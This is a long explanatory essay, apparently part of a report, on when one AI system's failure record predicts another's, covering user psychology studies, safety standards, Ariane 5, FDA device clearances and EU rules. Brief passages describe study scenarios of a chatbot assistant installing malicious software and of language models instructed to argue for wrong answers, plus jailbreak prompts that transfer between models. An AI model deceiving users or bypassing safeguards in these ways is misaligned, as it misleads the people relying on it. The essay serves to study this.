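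The harness had a similar effect on the earlier model. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations.

A fault in another company's product also involved lost reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why its programming assistant got worse in March and April 2026. Engineers meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort, and it later added a prompt that limited the length of replies and reduced scores on one test by 3%. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

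Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because not all staff were using the public version of the product. The model's good record was therefore poor evidence about the assistant built on it. Yet OpenAI's engineers, who had a different model and product, would have been familiar with the cause of the forgetfulness. Losing earlier reasoning can harm any system that relies on it over many steps.

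### When a system's record still counts

A system's failure rate $r$ depends on the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, and on the probability of failing on each input, $f(x)$. A past rate is direct evidence about the future only while both stay the same and the operator counts failures in the same way. The probabilities $f(x)$ stay the same only if the parameters, settings and surrounding software are unchanged and people check the output as carefully as before. The mix of inputs can differ between places, or change over time in the same place.

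Other lessons still apply when more of the conditions change. To predict whether one patient's record will produce the same wrong score again, an engineer needs the same model and software, but the hospital's other patients can change. A type of failure may persist after retraining, as poor performance on pixelated photographs did.

Nothing in use stays completely fixed, so it helps to know how much a small change can matter. Suppose a share $\delta$ of uses now involves a new kind of input, and the rest are as before. The new failure rate $r'$ must satisfy

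$$(1-\delta)\,r\;\le\;r'\;\le\;(1-\delta)\,r+\delta$$

since the system could fail on none of the new inputs or on all of them. If it used to fail once in 1,000 uses and 2% of uses are new, the rate could now be as high as 2.1%, or about one in 48. An update that changes the output in 2% of uses weakens the record about as much, whether or not the law treats the result as a new system. The more reliable a system has been, the more a small change can add to its failure rate in proportion.

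But the old record still covers 98% of uses, so the operator only has to test the new inputs. If tests show that the system fails on at most 5% of them, its overall failure rate is at most 0.2%. This takes far fewer tests than proving a rate of 0.2% from scratch.

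## How people generalise from one AI failure to others

Someone who reads about an AI failure in the news usually has to guess how much it reveals about other systems, because they lack the record that an operator could compare with a system's current conditions. Psychologists and economists have studied how people make this guess.

### From one government algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. The experiments tested whether people who learn that one government algorithm has failed expect another to fail too, and whether people generalise as readily from one official's failure to another official.

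In one experiment, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The article blamed either an algorithm or a person, and the two versions were otherwise identical. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm or a person working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, depending on which version they had read, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a modest difference. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions had the same effect.

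Longoni and colleagues call this greater generalisation from algorithms than from people "algorithmic transference". They found it in several other groups and situations.

| What participants read about | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits in Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Benefit fraud checks (participants with a background in computing) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
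| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, with a note that the algorithms or people differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, algorithm or person decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| The same, but a person checks the next algorithm's result | 4.30 | – |

One proposed explanation is that people see algorithms as a group of outsiders, and outsiders as all alike. In one experiment, participants rated how similar algorithms are to one another at 5.60 out of 7, and how similar officials are at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap between the failures they expected from algorithms and from officials. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the next failure, so some may have called the algorithms alike to justify their prediction.

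The note about differences is a better test, because it should barely have changed the ratings if participants simply disliked algorithms. Participants read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms "share very few similarities". With the note, the rating for the next algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer clearly higher than the rating for a person. Scoring higher on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not reduce the effect.

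The main experiments had no group that rated an algorithm without first reading about a failure, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone read the article. In some experiments, participants learned that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but not whether algorithms or people make more of the mistakes.

The effect also disappeared when a person would use the next algorithm's result to make the final decision. Participants evidently expected this person to catch mistakes, although people who supervise an accurate system often stop checking it.

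Generalising in this way could cost people money. In an experiment with 201 people who had or were expecting children, those who read about a faulty algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), they averaged 3.97, compared with 2.93 for those who read about a person's mistakes. The question was hypothetical, and some participants might still apply if they needed the money.

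### From one AI to all of them

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied moral judgements by having participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for late work. A comparison group read that it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to do various immoral things.

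In the first experiment, with about 720 people, the misdeed raised this rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. The rating rose from 2.51 to 3.61 for AIs but only from 4.05 to 4.15 for humans.

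The "double standard" is therefore a difference in how much one misdeed changed people's opinion. Participants still thought humans more likely than AIs to behave immorally, even after reading about a bad AI. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, but didn't test this. Another possibility is that participants had met thousands of people and few AIs, so a single example had more effect on their opinion of AIs.

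*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* offers a third explanation. In four experiments, people again generalised more from AI errors than from human ones, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from mistakes. That belief is a stronger reason to expect the same system to repeat its error than to expect the error in another company's system, which may never have had the fault.

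### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

People also judge an AI by the kind of mistake it makes. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume tasks that are easy for humans are easy for AI. People who assume this would see a failure on an easy task as proof that the AI is bad at everything.

One study used 414 school maths problems to test this kind of generalisation. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right and the people tested got 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on problems that people found easy. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve one problem, learned how it had done on another, and then revised their prediction. They lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem. This was a mistake, because a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether this model would solve it.

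Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some participants saw errors that a person might make, and others saw stranger ones. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install the seat or, more strangely, recommend baby food. Parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

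The strange errors reduced participants' belief in Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the ordinary ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw ordinary ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. All the errors came from the same chatbot, so the two groups' different estimates of its accuracy couldn't both be right.

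These experiments are about one AI doing different tasks or making different errors, and the maths results come from an old model. But they suggest why some failures in the news affect people's opinion of AI so strongly. A self-driving car that stops for no visible reason seems more stupid than one that misjudges a gap in traffic. A strange failure can still help predict similar failures, though. If an image classifier can't recognise a cow on a beach, it has probably learned a shortcut, and other classifiers may have learned one too.

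People generalise between some tasks but not others. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which people used a language model's performance in maths to judge its ability in physics, but not its knowledge of literature.

### Several systems side by side

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have mostly measured trust in one system at a time. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* summarises three patterns from this work. Trust at any moment depends heavily on trust just before, failures lower it more than successes raise it, and it stabilises as people gain experience with the system.

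If one of two patient monitors keeps giving false alarms, the nurse watching them may start ignoring the other. That would be dangerous if the first monitor just has a loose sensor, but sensible if both get their readings through the same faulty cable.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied whether distrust spreads between algorithms that help with different tasks. It found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

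Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants use a simulated assistant that did several jobs, as current chatbots do. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every round. Each additional 10 points in their final estimate of the assistant's accuracy on one task went with 3 to 4 additional points in their first estimate for the next.

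Biswas and colleagues set too strict a standard by assuming that a rational person would have started afresh with each task. Participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the accuracies, and in real products a weak model may well be weak at several tasks. Within each task, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified, so they weren't simply overreacting to what they had just seen.

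### When the inference is sound

Longoni and colleagues think that people overgeneralise, because government agencies buy their systems from various companies or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. But the researchers didn't compare any systems, and different suppliers can produce similar failures. In one study, speech recognisers from all five companies tested did worse on Black speakers, and language models from different developers often give the same wrong answers. Nobody measured the true probability that Kentucky's algorithm will fail, and a rating from 1 to 7 can't be compared with a probability.

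Suppose a share $q$ of benefit algorithms has a serious fault, and Arkansas's turns out to be one of them. Let $s$ be the probability that Kentucky's algorithm shares whatever caused the fault, such as a component from the same supplier. If it does, assume that it has the fault too. If it doesn't, its chance of having a fault is the same as any other algorithm's. Then

$$P(\text{Kentucky faulty}\mid\text{Arkansas faulty})=s+(1-s)\,q$$

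With $q$ at 10% and $s$ at 20%, the probability is 28%, nearly three times what it was before the news. If the reader then learns that the two systems have nothing relevant in common, the probability falls back to 10%. Participants who lowered their ratings after reading the note about different contractors were therefore adjusting in the right direction.

One algorithm's failure can also be evidence about another, even without a shared cause, if the reader doesn't know how common such failures are. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 10% or 50% of such algorithms are faulty, so she starts with a 30% estimate that Kentucky's is faulty. If someone picks one algorithm at random and finds it faulty, the higher figure becomes five times as likely as the lower one, and her estimate for Kentucky's rises to 43%. If she already knew from long experience that 30% of officials are bad at this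 job, finding one bad official would leave her estimate for the next at 30%. She would then be right to react more strongly to the algorithm's failure than to the official's, even if she doesn't believe that algorithms are all alike.

But journalists look for failures rather than picking algorithms at random. If each of the 50 states has its own algorithm, they will almost certainly find a faulty one whether the share of faulty algorithms is 10% or 50%. A single story is therefore almost no evidence about which figure is right, and the reader's estimate should stay near 30% unless Kentucky's system might share the cause of the reported failure. She would learn more from the number of states with faulty algorithms.

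To judge whether a second system is likely to fail like the first, a newspaper reader needs to know how she came to hear about the failure, what caused it, whether the second system shares that cause, and roughly how common such failures are. She rarely knows all of this, though she may know enough to ask Kentucky who supplied its algorithm. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that the agency could reassure her by saying its system is different, but it should say so only if someone has checked.

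### Trusting a system because another did well

People generalise from an AI's successes in the same way. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, someone who finished the picture task believing that the assistant was 90% accurate would start the next task with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than someone who finished it believing the assistant was 60% accurate. That extra confidence was misplaced if the next task was grammar, where the assistant was usually wrong.

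Dreyfuss and Raux found that people can keep making this mistake despite plenty of feedback. Participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems, but 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both. When the researchers removed the AI's name and other human touches and called it a "black box", only 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

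People may also trust a chatbot before they have seen whether its answers are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with live language models that the researchers had told to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when participants found out that the advice was wrong. With feedback after each question, they followed consistently right models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, they still followed the consistently wrong models 48% of the time. Their initial trust may have come from good experiences with other chatbots or from the model's confident tone, but the experiments didn't separate the two.

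When failures are rarer than successes, one success is weaker evidence than one failure. Suppose the reader who was unsure whether 10% or 50% of algorithms are faulty learns that a randomly chosen one works well. Her estimate of the chance that Kentucky's is faulty should fall from 30% to 24%, whereas a failure would have raised it to 43%. It can therefore be reasonable to lose trust faster than one gains it. Suppliers also choose which successes to advertise, just as reporters look for failures, so a successful demonstration of one product is often poor evidence about the next.

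## Rules that let evidence from one system count for another

Suppliers want a good record on one product to count for the next, because testing everything from scratch is slow and expensive. Engineers and regulators have therefore written rules on when an old record can replace new tests. The rules differ in what the old and new products must have in common. Some are older than today's AI but now apply to it.

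### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety equipment in places such as chemical plants. Suppliers normally comply by following its rules for developing products. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, "proven in use" is the alternative for a product they developed another way that has a long record of safe operation. For hardware, the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, according to the controls maker Omron. If the conditions differ at all, the supplier also needs analysis and tests.

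The length of record needed depends on the failure rate the supplier wants to claim. A device that fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour has a probability of $e^{-\lambda T}$ of running for $T$ hours without a failure. To claim with confidence $C$ that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$, the supplier needs a failure-free record of

$$T\ge\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

The lowest of the standard's four safety levels allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Claiming that a system meets this limit takes about 300,000 hours without a failure for 95% confidence, and about 460,000 for 99%. Each higher level takes ten times as long as the one below. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives the same hours for 90% and 95% confidence, which is stricter than the formula behind the figures above.

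The calculation is valid only if the new use has the same mix of inputs as the old one and the supplier notices every failure. Ladkin objects that the 2010 edition of the standard requires only "sufficiently similar" use for software. In his invented example, a temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The plants it ran in rarely got very hot, and when one did, its operators shut it down and the sensor restarted. A new plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day, which is within the sensor's specification. The supplier has kept the same software but has had to replace some chips, and the new ones produce more error signals in the heat. When four of these signals arrive at once, which the software has never had to handle before, its error log overflows and it stops working. This happens about every two weeks, although the software's safety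 level allows it only about once in ten years.

A record measured in years can mislead too. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes studying a "proven in use" claim for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner wanted to use their software in new reactors on the grounds that it had operated for four or five decades without a failure. If such software acts only in emergencies, decades of operation may include very few occasions on which it could have failed. A specification from the standards body IEC (2016) covers proven-in-use claims for existing software only at the two lowest safety levels.

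ISO 26262, the ISO safety standard for road vehicles, includes a proven-in-use argument (ISO, 2018). At the strictest level, the supplier must show fewer than one relevant incident per billion hours, with only 70% confidence. By the formula above, that takes 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would reach this in four years, but only if the software stayed unchanged. A developer that retrains its driving model every few months would never accumulate enough hours on one version.

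DO-178C, the aviation guidance on aircraft software, has a similar rule. A developer can ask the authorities to accept a product's service history in place of some of the usual evidence. The authorities consider how long the record is, how reliably operators reported problems, how many errors occurred, whether anyone has modified the software, and whether the old operating environment is relevant to the new one.

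### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 32 seconds after lift-off because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movements in space. Part of it aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let engineers quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked, according to the Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

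Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number that depended on this speed became too large for the format the software was converting it to. The engineers had identified seven numbers that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4.

The rocket's backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way 0.05 seconds before the active one. Both units shut down, as their specification required after any such error. The engineers had written that rule for random hardware faults, which a backup is likely to survive. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

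The software's probability of failing on each input, $f(x)$, was the same on both rockets. Only the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, had changed. Values above the limit never occurred on Ariane 4, so even a thousand more successful flights would not have revealed the fault. A ground test with simulated signals for Ariane 5's planned flight could have revealed it, but the engineers had left the new flight path out of the unit's specification and test requirements. Simulations after the accident reproduced the failure.

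The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board rejected the view that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended that suppliers state the limits within which their software works. If the suppliers had stated a limit on horizontal speed, engineers could have compared it with the rocket's flight path before launch. Such limits are harder to state for a trained model, because its developers often don't know which inputs it can't handle.

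### Medical devices with a predecessor

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Devices of low or moderate risk with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route instead.

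A new device can work by an entirely different method from its predicate. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 back to a device without AI. The share was similar in 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 50 of the 141 main predicates cited that year weren't on the FDA's list of AI devices.

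The task can also change from one device to the next. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced 25 programs that help doctors diagnose disease from medical images back to two originals. One of these, OsteoDetect, finds bone fractures. The FDA cleared Transpara, which looks for breast lesions, as equivalent to OsteoDetect, and then cleared more breast programs as equivalent to Transpara. The maker of a program that finds collapsed lungs also cited a fracture detector as its equivalent, and the maker of one that diagnoses coronary artery disease from ultrasound cited a breast ultrasound program.

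However, Youssef and colleagues found no such mismatches among the 67 programs that only flag urgent scans for a doctor to read first. In *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?*, the consultancy Innolitics counted at least 85 clearances with a predicate for another body region among 1,457 AI records, or about 6%. In one unusual case, an app that reads urine test strips with a phone camera had a desktop laboratory analyser as its predicate.

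A fracture detector's record is weak evidence of how often a breast cancer detector will miss a tumour, because the two analyse different images and could rely on different shortcuts. The fracture detector's failures could still help testers decide what to check, such as whether the breast cancer detector does worse at a new hospital. But outsiders can't easily compare how developers made the programs. Youssef and colleagues examined 98 programs and found that only one had accessible training data and none had a description of how people had labelled the images.

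A new device often has evidence beyond its predicate. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 AI devices. Another 218 had no such study, and the information was missing for the remaining 180.

### What recalls show

A Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, means that a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) studied medical devices in general, not only those with AI. It found that devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues) used a broader definition of recall and found a smaller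 effect in 35,176 devices. On average, 11.4% were recalled, and the probability was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none.

A predecessor's failures therefore help predict a successor's. The cause could be a shared design or manufacturer, or some types of device may be risky whoever makes them. Yet the rules let a manufacturer cite a predicate that has had a Class I recall. The National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* quotes the FDA's response that there had been fewer than 150 such recalls in five years, compared with more than 120,000 devices cleared through the route. Serious recalls are rare by that count, but relying on a recalled predicate could still be risky.

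For AI devices the evidence is less clear. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. This may be partly because many AI devices haven't been on the market long enough to have a late recall.

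Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of AI devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank once they accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% risk with one, and both estimates were very uncertain. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so many of the recalls may have had nothing to do with the trained model.

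Recall rates are also a poor way to compare approval routes. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices approved through the FDA's strictest route had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. That route is for the riskiest devices, so the result doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices less safe. A fairer test of the 510(k) rule would compare AI devices that have close predicates with those that have distant ones, matched for risk and time on the market.

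### Changes approved in advance

Ordinarily, a manufacturer may need a new clearance when it retrains a model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer agree on certain changes with the FDA beforehand. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. The manufacturer can then release updates without applying again, as long as they follow the plan.

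Suppose the maker of a sepsis score plans to retrain it every six months on recent patients. The plan might require each new version to catch at least as many septic patients as the old one on a fixed set of records, with no more false alarms. Adding a blood test to the inputs would be outside the plan and might need a new application.

Such a plan relies partly on the manufacturer's procedure, so the tests it specifies matter a great deal. Sheng and Lu found that updated language models failed some maths problems that the old versions had solved, even though their overall accuracy on the full set had risen. Those updates would have passed under a plan that checked only overall accuracy. For the sepsis score, it would be safer to check results separately for patients whose sepsis the old version detected, and for groups such as those with no lactate result.

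Few manufacturers use these plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, which need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to its intended purpose or a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count if the provider specified them in advance. Under an amendment made in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

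### When one general-purpose model can stand in for another

A general-purpose model, like the one behind a chatbot, has no single intended use to compare. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, whose duties under the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2025.

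The code allows a provider to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk, such as help with cyberattacks. The reference model must already have been through a full risk assessment, and the provider must know enough about how it works. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
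- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks of dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences;
- the provider knows of no difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies may not need testing by independent outside evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its provider also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

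The benchmark condition makes sense if a less capable model can do less harm, but benchmarks of ability don't measure what a model tends to do with that ability or how easily users can get around its safeguards. Chang and colleagues found that small models trained in separate runs on the same data were vulnerable to partly different prompts. Even if two such models had equal scores and no known difference in design, showing that the first resists a list of prompts would not prove that the second does. Outside evaluators might find the prompts that work on the second model, but the exemption could mean that nobody asks them to test it.

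Developers have also set rules for their own models. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. The new model needed its own comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable", which meant that it either showed a gain on automated tests equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute or had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this rule may not be its current practice.

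Comparing each new model with the last one assessed keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed. If each model were three times as far along this scale as the one before, the second successor would be nine times as far along as the assessed model and would need its own assessment, but comparing it only with its immediate predecessor would show a threefold change. The 510(k) route lets changes add up this way because the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, which is how a prostate cancer program's chain of predicates came to include a fracture detector.

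### Same design, same purpose or same ability

| Rule | What has to match | Same design needed? | Same purpose needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven in use | The component and its conditions of use | Yes | Only if it affects the conditions |
| Aviation service history | The software and its operating environment | Yes, or changes assessed | Only if it affects the environment |
| 510(k) | Intended use, with no new kinds of safety question | No | Yes, broadly interpreted |
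| Change control plan | The device, apart from changes agreed in advance | Mostly | Yes |
| AI Act, substantial modification | The assessed system, apart from planned changes | Mostly | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Risks, benchmark scores and known safety-relevant features | No, if the differences don't add risk | No |
| Anthropic's 2024 rule | Ability, within a set margin and period | No | No |

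None of these rules requires the supplier to identify a shared cause of failure. The proven-in-use rule is the best founded, because the same design will fail on the same inputs whatever the cause, but Ariane 5 shows that it depends on checking the inputs as carefully as the design. The 510(k) rule has weaker support when the products use different methods. Products for the same task often share types of failure, as the speech recognisers did, but their failure rates can differ widely.

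The main argument for lenient rules is speed. In 2024 the median AI device took 151 days to get through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo, though the De Novo devices were also more novel. A delay can harm patients if the new device is better than what their hospital uses now. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, one of Everhart's co-authors, says that the 510(k) route "energizes innovation and competition", although she also favours more regulatory guidance on certain device characteristics (*Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, Medical Xpress, 2023, provided by the University of Minnesota).

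Strict rules can have perverse effects too. In Ladkin's example, the supplier fixes its sensor and collects another half-million hours without a failure, but a new customer needs the next safety level, which requires millions of such hours. The customer buys from a competitor that records far less about its products in use and qualified its software with paperwork on how it was developed. A rule that restarts the record after every change can also discourage a supplier from fixing a known fault.

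A lenient rule can save a supplier months of testing while leaving users to bear the harm when the product fails, as when medical software misses a patient's tumour. A supplier can also rely on an earlier record and still run some tests. Ariane 5's engineers, for example, could have kept the Ariane 4 software and tested it on the new flight path, which would have cost far less than the rocket.

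## Judging a deployed system with evidence from others

An evaluator, such as a hospital's buyer or a regulator's engineer, may have a few weeks of tests on the system she is judging and years of other people's experience with other systems. Even if no rule lets her substitute that experience for tests, she can use it to decide what to test and sometimes to estimate how often the system will fail. She can borrow lists of past failures, the inputs that caused them, failure-predicting software, repairs, and failure rates. Researchers have measured how well most of these carry over from one system to another.

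### Lists of past failures

The aviation industry records failures in databases so that engineers can prevent repeats. McGregor (2020) argues in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies repeated AI mistakes because they had no such collection, and presents the AI Incident Database to fill the gap. It then held more than 1,000 reports. By 2024 it had over 3,300, from about 1,200 websites, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Several reports can describe one incident, and *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) counts 874 incidents in January 2025.

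The editors call a repeat a variant, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as an event with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier incident. But the editors often don't know the cause. Public databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these mostly contain high-level information. A journalist is unlikely to learn, for example, that a chatbot's fault came from the instructions its developer gave to the people who rated its answers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tries to improve on this for AI agents by requiring entries to describe the mechanism of the failure.

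A list of incidents can still suggest what to check. In one incident in the database, a personnel system dismissed employees without human oversight. Someone assessing a hiring tool could check whether it can also act before a person approves the decision, even if the two products share no code.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) compiles a timeline of AI failures and predicts that they will become more frequent and more serious, a prediction repeated in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018). This could come true even if every system became more reliable. If people use AI ten times as often and the failure rate halves, there will be five times as many failures. Lists based on news reports also have a reporting bias, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges, so the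 number of reported incidents can rise just because journalists have become more interested in AI.

Yampolskiy also argues that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be an unrecoverable catastrophe. If he is right, a list of past failures would not help with the worst one, because that failure would be listed only after it had happened.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that forecasters in aviation, epidemiology and cybersecurity use past records to predict future incidents. No one seems to have tested whether AI incident lists can predict the failures of a particular new system. In a simple test, one group of testers would study all listed incidents up to a certain date, a second group would not, and both would then look for failures in a newer system. If the first group found more real failures in the same time, the list would have proved useful.

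### Inputs that made another system fail

The Danish Technological Institute develops robots that take apart used laptops for repair and resale. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that find the screws. All three have the same architecture but learned from different photographs. One set showed only screws, another added other objects, and a third added fixtures.

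The researchers wrote a program called PROBE, which looks for small, faint patches of colour that make a model miss, mislabel or misplace an object. They ran it on each model separately, using 25 photographs that none of the models had trained on, and then tried each model's patches on the other two. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Model tested | Patches from the screws-only model | Patches from the other-objects model | Patches from the fixtures model |
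|---|---|---|---|
| Screws only | 42.9% | 29.8% | 18.4% |
| Other objects added | 16.6% | 37.3% | 8.3% |
| Fixtures added | 0.8% | 2.4% | 15.2% |

No figure is close to 100% because many patches didn't fool even the model that PROBE had developed them on. The screws-only model failed often whatever the source of the patches. Patches from a purely random search made it fail 13% to 24% of the time, so some of the apparent transfer in its row is due to its general fragility rather than a weakness it shares with the other models.

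The bottom row matters most to an evaluator. Someone who tested the fixtures model only with patches from the screws-only model would have seen it fail 0.8% of the time and might have approved it. PROBE's search on the fixtures model itself found patches that made it fail 19 times as often. Testing a system with inputs that made another one fail is an easy way to find faults, but passing that test is weak evidence that the system has none. The experiment used 25 photographs and one architecture, so the exact percentages won't apply elsewhere.

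### Predictors and monitors

An evaluator can also use other models' results to predict where a new model is likely to fail. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) collected the results of 18 language models on 2,664 tasks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. Saban, who works at Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, grouped these tasks mainly by which models had failed them, so a group could contain both programming problems and general-knowledge questions. Saban then left out one model at a time and predicted which groups of tasks it would mostly fail.

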